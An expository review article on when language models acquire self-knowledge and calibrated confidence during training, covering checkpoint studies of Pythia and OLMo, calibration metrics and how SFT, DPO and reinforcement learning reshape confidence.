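# When language models become able to predict their own outputs, abilities and limits during training

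## What self-knowledge means in a language model and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Users can ask such a model about itself, for example how likely its last answer is to be right, whether it could complete a certain programming task, or what it would say to a different prompt. Here, a model has self-knowledge to the extent that it answers such questions accurately. Many papers instead use the term metacognition, which in psychology means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* that the term has no agreed meaning for language models, so it is safer to check what the researchers in each study asked the model and how they scored its answers.

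A network starts training with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and no self-knowledge. Two months and several trillion tokens later, it may have a good deal. To find out when that self-knowledge developed, and whether it did so gradually or suddenly, researchers need a record of the training in between.

### Training stages and checkpoints

Language models are trained in stages, each starting from the weights of the previous one. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe for the open OLMo 2 models in which pretraining takes 90 to 95 percent of the base model's training computation and mid-training takes the rest. Mid-training keeps the same objective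 but uses a smaller, selected mixture of higher-quality web pages, academic papers, and synthetic math problems meant to improve skills the model is weak in. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, still by predicting the next token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In the OLMo models, the reward comes mostly from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical result is correct, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).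 Many commercial assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects human preferences.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 to 100 billion on long documents. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days to reach the end of base training and about nine more for post-training. Post-training affects what a model says about itself far more than its short duration suggests.

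A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers with a series of checkpoints can ask each one the same question and see when the answers become accurate. Most developers publish only the final weights or offer only paid access to the finished model, so research on this subject relies heavily on two model families whose developers also release earlier checkpoints.

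Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) at the research group EleutherAI introduced a suite of language models called *Pythia*. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, then trained all eight again on a copy of the data with near-duplicates removed. Each run covers about 300 billion tokens and has 154 checkpoints: one at initialization, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Among earlier suites, they count one checkpoint per model for GPT-3, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. Researchers can also reconstruct exactly which text a Pythia model had seen by each checkpoint.

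OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is newer and larger than Pythia and covers more of the training pipeline. Ai2 publishes the data, thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and the model as it stood after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, whereas Pythia stops at pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on where machine self-reports come from, notes that Pythia's corpus predates the wide circulation of assistant transcripts, while OLMo's includes them. An OLMo base model can therefore have learned how AI assistants usually talk about themselves from its pretraining text, which is a much less likely explanation for anything a Pythia model says.

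Open data also let researchers run experiments. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes one in which Hoyeon Chang and colleagues restarted OLMo's training from early, middle and late checkpoints and added new facts to the data about every 100 steps. The model's confidence in a fact jumped just after exposure, faded as training continued on other text, and jumped again when the fact reappeared.

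### Five kinds of self-knowledge

Questions about the self fall into five groups, which differ in what would make the answer true.

| Kind | Example question | What researchers check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right | "You answered Canberra. How likely is that to be correct?" | Whether the answer is correct |
| Extent of knowledge | "Do you know who won the 1932 Tour de France?" | How often the model answers correctly when asked |
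| Success at a task | "Here is a programming task. What is your chance of completing it?" | Whether the finished work passes |
| Own outputs and tendencies | "If someone gave you this prompt, would you choose the risky option?" | What the model does when it gets the prompt |
| Own internal state | "Which of these two sentences did we disturb while you were reading?" | What the experimenter did to the network |

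The distinction between the top two rows comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that it will answer a question correctly, judged before any answer is proposed. P(True) is a judgment about the world, since Canberra is the capital of Australia whoever proposes that answer. P(IK) concerns the model, since another model might know an answer that this one doesn't. But Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to estimate P(IK) might be learning how hard questions are in general rather than what it knows, and the same concern applies to every kind of self-knowledge.

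To forecast its success at a task, a model must also account for the chance of going wrong somewhere in a series of actions. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks. Each model sees only the task description and estimates its probability of success before it starts. If that estimate were reliable, an operator could use it to decide when to pass the task to a stronger model.

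A model may predict a property of a single reply or a general tendency in its replies. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) test the first kind of prediction, for example by asking for the second character of the model's continuation of "Early in 1931, the". They ask for a property because a model asked to predict the whole reply could ignore the request for a prediction and just answer the prompt. A tendency is a rate over many situations, and a model might simulate one reply correctly without being able to state the rate.

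Questions about internal state concern activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturb the activations at one of two sentences and ask the model which sentence was affected. The experimenters know the right answer because they made the change themselves. Even within this group, the abilities may not share a mechanism. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, found that the layer to which one of its tests was most sensitive came earlier in the network than it did for the other tests.

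### Scoring confidence

To score a model's confidence, a researcher needs a confidence number for each answer and a verdict of right or wrong. The number can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer tokens, or from a percentage the model states when asked. Hedging and refusals also indicate confidence, but less precisely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

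Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration then means

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so the usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

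$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends on how predictions are grouped into bins, which varies between studies. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into ten bins, while *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ten bins of equal width. Trends within a study are therefore more reliable than small differences between studies.

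The Brier score avoids bins and takes the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $p^+$ and $p^-$. Then

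$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-),$$

where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

A model can do perfectly on either calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, gets 250 right, as expected from blind guessing, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.25. All the answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.25, so the ECE is 0, which is perfect calibration. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence scores don't help identify the right answers. If the model instead gave its right answers a confidence of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8, the AUROC would rise to 1, because a threshold of 0.85 would separate them without error. The ECE would then be 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.625, which is very poor calibration.

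Zhu and colleagues found that Pythia models came close to the constant guesser on a multiple-choice exam. The models' accuracy was near chance, but their ECE still fell as model size increased.

The Brier score depends on both properties, but it has to be compared with a baseline. The constant guesser scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Lower is better, so this beats the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would score on a test where half the answers are right, even though neither guesser can tell right answers from wrong ones. Since accuracy changes during training, a Brier score can change between two checkpoints even when self-knowledge has not.

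A confidence estimate can achieve a high AUROC, even alongside a low ECE, by reflecting only how hard each question is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty and a confidence estimate based only on that difficulty, regardless of the answer given. The estimate reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

Yes-or-no reports are described with different terms, sensitivity and criterion. When researchers ask a model whether they have altered its activations, sensitivity is how well its answers distinguish altered cases from unaltered ones, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it answers yes. Two people with equally good hearing can get different results on the same hearing test because one presses the button at the faintest hint of a tone and the other waits to be sure. Post-training can also change how readily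 a model answers yes. Fornasiere and colleagues concluded that DPO raised the criterion of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model without reducing its sensitivity. If researchers counted only the yes answers, they would mistake this change for a loss of self-knowledge.

A network may also contain information that never reaches its answers. To check for this, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information directly from the network's activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares probe results with the model's own answers across pretraining checkpoints, because studying the answers alone cannot show whether the information or the ability to report it develops first.

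### Privileged access

Deciding what counts as self-knowledge is harder than choosing a score. It is odd to call a forecast self-knowledge if anyone could have made it by looking at the question, as with the difficulty-only estimator in the simulation. Philosophers of mind use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from the way others know them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behavior.

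A language model shows self-knowledge if it predicts its own behavior better than another model with the same information does. Binder and colleagues train a model, M1, to predict its own behavior, and then train a second model, M2, on the same examples of M1's behavior. If M1 still predicts its own behavior better than M2 does on unseen tasks, it seems to be using information that the examples do not contain. They also require self-predictions to be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, because a model that produces even numbers 80 percent of the time can score 80 percent by always predicting "even".

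In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also require that introspection yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They offer a counterexample to the definition in Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which counts a report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state helped to cause it. Someone takes a sleeper's temperature, shows them the thermometer reading when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. The sleeper's answer is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, but nobody would call it introspection.

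Their experiments concern a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always judged it high when the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when it had asked for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence.

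Which definition is better depends on the use. For oversight, Song and colleagues' definition is better, because a self-report that an outside evaluator could match adds little to having the evaluator. A model's forecast of its own behavior may still be useful without privileged access, since the model is already available and querying it takes little compute. But such a forecast should not be taken as evidence about the model's inner workings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) shows how easily one could make that mistake. Different language models agree with the same statements at strongly correlated rates, so a description of the typical model fits most of them fairly well. Only predictions about behavior peculiar to one model test its self-knowledge.

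### Four sources of evidence

Evidence on when self-knowledge appears comes from four sorts of comparison, and they hold different things fixed.

Checkpoints within a single pretraining run hold the model's size and architecture fixed and vary the amount of training. Only they can show when an ability appears during pretraining and how it develops, and their spacing limits how precisely they can do so. Fornasiere and colleagues tested ten checkpoints of their OLMo model, and a jump between two neighboring checkpoints in such a series could have taken the whole interval or a small part of it. Early checkpoints also fail for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. The untrained network never answered "A" or "B", so the researchers gave the same checkpoints ordinary comprehension questions to find out when wrong answers became informative.

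Checkpoints saved after each training stage can link a change to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, but there are usually far fewer of them than there are pretraining checkpoints. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which tracks how OLMo 3 acquires facts, uses 100 checkpoints from pretraining and one from each of the five later points it examines. Each stage also changes both the data and the objective, and it starts from the model the previous stage produced, so the published models show the effect of DPO only on a model that has already had SFT. Retraining can separate the effects of the two stages. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a run that applies DPO directly to the OLMo base model. OLMo 3 also goes through mid-training and a long-document run between its last pretraining checkpoint and the released base model, so it would be a mistake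 to treat those two as the same model when joining a pretraining curve to a comparison of stages.

Comparing models of different sizes that were trained the same way isolates the effect of the number of parameters. Pythia is one such series, and Kadavath and colleagues used another, private to Anthropic, with models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. These comparisons show whether larger models have better self-knowledge after training on the same amount of text, but by themselves they don't show when in training the difference arose. Training also varied slightly across the Pythia series, since the smaller models used higher learning rates.

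Successive commercial releases provide the only evidence on the strongest models, but this evidence is the hardest to interpret because a new version usually changes size, data and post-training together, and the developer seldom says by how much. The results also differ between studies. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, except among Claude models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found the most introspective awareness in the most capable Claude models it tested. It also found that some older models were reluctant to take part, and that variants trained not to refuse did better. Part of any improvement across versions may therefore come from greater willingness to answer.

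Developers could publish some of the missing figures but mostly do not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3. Outsiders can download OLMo's weights and measure its calibration themselves, but for the closed models they have only what the paid interface returns.

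## Calibrated probabilities in pretraining

During pretraining, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, though nobody asks it how sure it is. By the end of the run, these probabilities are usually close to the frequencies with which the tokens occur. Pretraining therefore acts most directly on the first of the five kinds of self-knowledge, the probability of being right. The probabilities approach the frequencies because of the loss, the quantity that the optimizer reduces.

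### How the loss penalizes miscalibration

At each position in the training text, cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, so it is large when the model is confident in the wrong token.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use an example that also works for single tokens. In a large group of contexts, a model gives its favorite token a probability of 0.7, but that token comes next only 60 percent of the time. Counting all other tokens as one alternative, the average loss is

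$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696.$$

If the model lowered the probability to 0.6, the loss would be

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.673.$$

Loss would fall by 0.023 per token without the model learning anything about any particular context. The model would still rank the same tokens highest and be right just as often.

Training pushes the weights towards this saving. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each token $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $q_k$. The slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to a score is

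$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \mathbb{1}[Y = k],$$

where the last term is 1 if token $k$ came next and 0 if it didn't. Averaged over the group, the slope for the favorite token is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is exactly the gap between confidence and frequency. The optimizer lowers the score until the gap closes. If the model were underconfident, the slope would be negative and the score would rise. But the weights can make this correction only if something in the network's activations marks the contexts that need it.

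Calibration is a small part of what a model has to learn. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate it from the rest of the loss. Write $X$ for the context, $Y$ for the next token, $q$ for the model's prediction and $c(q)$ for the true frequencies of next tokens across all contexts where the model predicts $q$. Then

$$L = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{unpredictability of text}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q)}_{\text{information the model misses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(c(q)\,\|\,q)}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

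No model can reduce the first term. The second shrinks as the model extracts more information from the context, and the third is zero for a calibrated model. The second and third terms can fall at very different times. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, but its second term is still large. Trained models have little calibration error left. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 checkpoints from Pythia and other open families, the loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34 percent.

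This argument applies to text like the training text, and a model's own writing can drift away from that. During pretraining the model predicts each token from the human text before it, but when it writes a long passage it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including the odd ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' average uncertainty while writing with their loss on human text. The two are equal in a calibrated model. In Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, the uncertainty rose above the loss as the passages got longer.

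For Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap shrank with model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only 11 percent smaller. For programming solutions, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the gap. A base model can therefore be well calibrated when it predicts the next token of a human text but poorly calibrated 1,000 tokens into text it generates itself.

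### Three tasks across Pythia's training

In an early study of calibration across training checkpoints, Zhu and colleagues compared the finished Pythia models at all eight sizes, then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. They used its checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, at each doubling from step 2,000, and at the final step, 143,000.

The models did three tasks. In the first, they predicted the next token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile, the corpus that Pythia trained on. The second used T-REx, a set of Wikipedia passages with the names of people, places and other entities marked, and the models had to predict the first token of a name. Each of these two tasks used 100,000 samples. The third was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering 57 subjects, and each prompt included five solved examples. In all three tasks, confidence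 was the probability a model gave its top choice.

On ordinary text, ECE fell very early in training and then stayed flat, while accuracy kept rising. Model size also had little effect, and all eight finished models had an ECE below 0.1. This fits the division of the loss, in which a model can remove its calibration error long before it has learned most of what it can from the context. The exact timing is unclear because there is no checkpoint between step 512 and step 2,000, by which point the model had read about 4 billion of its 300 billion tokens.

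Facts took longer. At steps 256 and 512 the model got almost no names right, however confident it was. After that, accuracy and calibration improved together, and both were clearly better in larger models.

A model that is already calibrated on ordinary text can be badly calibrated on names, and one likely reason is that names make up a small share of all tokens. Calibration over the whole corpus is an average, so it can hide overconfidence on one kind of token. To correct this overconfidence, the model has to recognize that a name is coming and that it is often wrong about names. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model to be calibrated on two test sets at once if it can easily estimate its own distribution of answers and also tell which set a question comes from.

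The exam results are the hardest to interpret. ECE fell with model size, as noted above, but it also fell during most of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's training, while accuracy barely rose. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models' confidence fell within a lower and narrower range. They suggest that larger models, though still unable to answer the questions, are "more aware of their own capability".

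But the larger models may only have moved closer to the constant guesser. As an overconfident model's average confidence falls towards 0.25, its ECE falls too, even if it is no more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. We should expect this drift from the loss argument, because a model that can't tell which letter is correct minimizes its expected loss by giving each letter a probability of 0.25. To do that, it has to learn a fact about exams, that the four letters are about equally common in answer keys.

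The stronger reading holds only if the larger models are more confident on the questions they answer correctly than on the ones they get wrong. AUROC would test this, but Zhu and colleagues report only ECE and reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence. If the stronger reading were right, the diagrams for this task should show a rising line, but they describe them as "very messy". Their evidence shows that larger models stop being overconfident on an exam they can't do, which is useful to anyone who reads their probabilities, but it doesn't show that the models' confidence distinguishes the questions they can answer from the ones they can't.

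At the last checkpoint, ECE on the exam rose again. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that the model had begun to overfit, or fit its training data too closely. This hypothesis is weak because overfitting should also have raised ECE on ordinary text, but ECE there stayed flat. The rise may also mean very little, since it is one high value in one training run, and for a model near chance, any small shift in average confidence changes ECE by about the same amount.

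Calibration also improved with size in other model families, steadily in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5 but with exceptions in LLaMA. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that later base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Yi 1.5 families are well calibrated on the exam, though they tested only finished models.

### From tokens to meanings

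On a multiple-choice exam, the answer is a single token. Most answers are longer and can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so its probability for any one wording is not its probability for the answer Paris.

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration over meanings instead. A function $B$ sorts the possible replies $z$ to a question $x$ into classes, so that all replies naming Paris fall into one class. The model's probability for class $k$ is the total probability of the replies in it:

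$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The most probable class, $k^*$, counts as the model's answer and $\pi_x(k^*)$ as its confidence. The model is calibrated if

$$\Pr\bigl(k^* \text{ is correct} \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

The researchers sample 50 replies to each question and measure the model's confidence in an answer as the share of replies that give it. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. This number is calculated from the replies rather than stated in them.

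Pretraining scores single tokens, so it is not obvious why it should produce calibration of this kind. Their explanation has three steps, and only the first has a full proof. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment from a certain family would lower its loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply in the top class by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, and then rescales so that the probabilities again add up to one:

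$$p'(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(\pi_x(k^*))\cdot \mathbb{1}[B_x(z)=k^*]\bigr).$$

The function $\tau$ can be any rule for raising or lowering confidence, such as reducing it whenever it is 0.7. This applies the earlier 70-and-60-percent example to whole answers.

The next step is to assume that pretraining will already have found any adjustment that would lower the loss and is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption. The assumption also explains why image classifiers, which are also neural networks, are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new data has begun to rise, while developers of language models monitor that loss and stop when it starts to rise.

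Such an adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answer, even if it can't tell which answer is right. A model writes one token at a time, so to make replies that name Paris less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, which may be "It" or "The", before any answer exists. This requires an estimate, from the question alone, of how likely its reply is to name Paris, and the model must update that estimate after each token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the network could make the adjustment if it had these estimates.

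If they are right, calibration over meanings depends on a kind of self-prediction. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each model and trained it to produce the model's own distribution of final answers directly from the question. They did this for three reply styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, and chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

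The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter learned the distribution well, and poorly calibrated where it did not. The poorly learned cases were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences, so the correlation comes largely from the difference between reasoning first and answering immediately. It is also based on only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one dataset. Even if an adapter can learn to predict a model's answers, the model may not be able to report them when asked.

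### Testing the theory's three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them in over 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these models, 28 were base models. Besides GSM8K, they used OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level math problems, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Every prompt included five solved examples.

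They first predicted that base models would be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly. Nearly all were, on all four datasets, whether they replied in a few words or a full sentence. Calibration error didn't depend much on size and was low even in models with less than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. In the multiple-choice results of Zhu and colleagues and of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence, so a claim that calibration "improves with scale" has to specify which kind.

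The second prediction was that reinforcement learning and preference training can harm calibration. The theory covers training on cross-entropy loss, which includes pretraining and SFT. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule it out. Many of the finished assistants were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, but most assistants go through several stages of post-training, so this comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible. A closer test compared the Mistral-7B base model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. However, this test covered only one model family, and Zhu and colleagues found that SFT does harm calibration.

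The third prediction concerned chain of thought. On a hard math problem, a model usually can't tell what its answer will be until it has worked through the steps, so it lacks the early estimate that the theory requires. Base models that were calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 replies. An answer that appears in 60 percent of replies gets a confidence of 0.6, which is far too low if such answers are almost always right. Assistants that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

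The results agree with all three predictions, although Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had reported versions of each with varying degrees of evidence. The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, so it is consistent with a base model being miscalibrated on, for instance, TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

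### Evidence from newer checkpoints

Nakkiran and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show when calibration over meanings appears. It might appear early if the adjustments are easy to learn, but confirming that would require testing a series of checkpoints. Few studies have followed calibration through the training of recent models. The small transformers in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) became better calibrated during pretraining, but they were learning artificial grammars.

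The closest study on full-scale models is *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, by Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026). They used pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and of Marin 8B, another open model. Their confidence measure resembles that of Nakkiran and colleagues. They searched for each checkpoint's ten most probable replies, grouped those with the same meaning and added up the probabilities within each group.

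Averaged over checkpoints at 40, 50, 90 and 100 percent of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 on TriviaQA, and the larger model had a lower one. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ECE was below 0.03 for both models. The AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.90, so OLMo's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which would not be possible if it gave the same confidence for every answer.

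These averages don't show whether calibration changed as training went on and accuracy rose. Even the earliest of the smaller model's four checkpoints had been trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as in Pythia's entire run. Accuracy was still rising, from 59.5 percent on TriviaQA at that checkpoint to 65.6 percent at the end.

Wang and colleagues tested whether confidence follows what the model learns or only reflects how hard the questions are. They assigned an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers, unchanged, to later checkpoints' answers. For the smaller OLMo model on TriviaQA, this copied confidence reached an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.884 for the later checkpoints' own confidence. Most of the apparent self-knowledge could therefore come from easy questions remaining easy as training continues.

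To remove this effect, Wang and colleagues selected questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. Copied confidence is the same for both answers, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The checkpoints' own confidence reached 0.733 in the smaller model and 0.808 in the larger one. Part of this could come from later checkpoints being both more accurate and more confident in general. But when they gave equal weight to questions the model had learned to answer and questions it had started to get wrong, the smaller model was still more confident in the right answer about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Confidence therefore changes with knowledge during pretraining, but only loosely.

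The researchers had to read this confidence from the probabilities of the replies. The checkpoints gave poor answers when asked to state their confidence, unless the researchers first trained them to do so.

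## What post-training does to confidence

Post-training usually makes language models overconfident, and most people use only post-trained models. An overconfident model may have lost information about which of its answers are right, or it may still have that information but express it on a distorted scale. Outsiders can fix only the second problem, by correcting the scale.

ECE doesn't separate the two cases, but AUROC often does, because it stays the same if all the confidences rise but keep their order. If AUROC falls, the confidence measure being scored has lost information about which answers are right. Even then, the network may contain that information, and a linear probe, a differently worded question or a little more training may recover it.

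### What each objective rewards

Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, A and B. A is right for 60 percent of them, and the model can't tell which. The calibrated probability for A is then 0.6 on each question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so if 60 percent of the training examples answer A, it moves the model's probability of A towards 0.6. This keeps the model calibrated only on questions like those in the examples, and only until it starts to memorize them.

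Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different optimum. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The slope with respect to A's raw score is $0.2\,q(1-q)$, so training keeps pushing the score up, whereas the slope of cross-entropy reaches zero at 0.6. In the end the model would always answer A, with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. This is why the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning.

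If A were right with frequency $p$, the slope would be $(2p-1)\,q(1-q)$. Confidence therefore rises fastest on the kinds of question where the model's answer is most reliable. A short training run may exaggerate confidence without changing the ranking of questions by confidence, while a very long run would push every confidence to 1 and erase that ranking.

DPO compares a preferred answer $y_w$ with a less preferred answer $y_l$:

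$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two answers, A and B, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the preference data favor A in 60 percent of pairs. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals 0.6, which requires the bracket to equal $\ln(1.5)/0.1 \approx 4.05$. A is then about 58 times as probable as B, so its probability is about 0.98. As Xie, Liu and Yao argue in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), DPO fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, not the probability of the answer itself.

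### Repairing confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, $T$, before converting them into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top answer. Take three equally large groups of two-option questions, with different gaps between the two raw scores:

| Gap between scores | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2.5$ |
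|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

If the model is right 88, 73 and 60 percent of the time in these groups, the change lowers its ECE from about 0.15 to 0. The groups stay in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same too. When questions have more than two options, their order by confidence can shift somewhat, but the model's top answer to each question never changes. If the score gap had been the same in all three groups, no temperature could have separated them.

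Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of an assistant they had trained with RLHF from their own base models. It looked very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Using the same temperature for all three matters because a separate correction for each could have hidden different kinds of damage. After the correction, the assistant's confidence also matched its accuracy over a range of confidence levels, which would be impossible for a model with no information about its errors. RLHF had therefore mostly changed the scale of this assistant's confidence.

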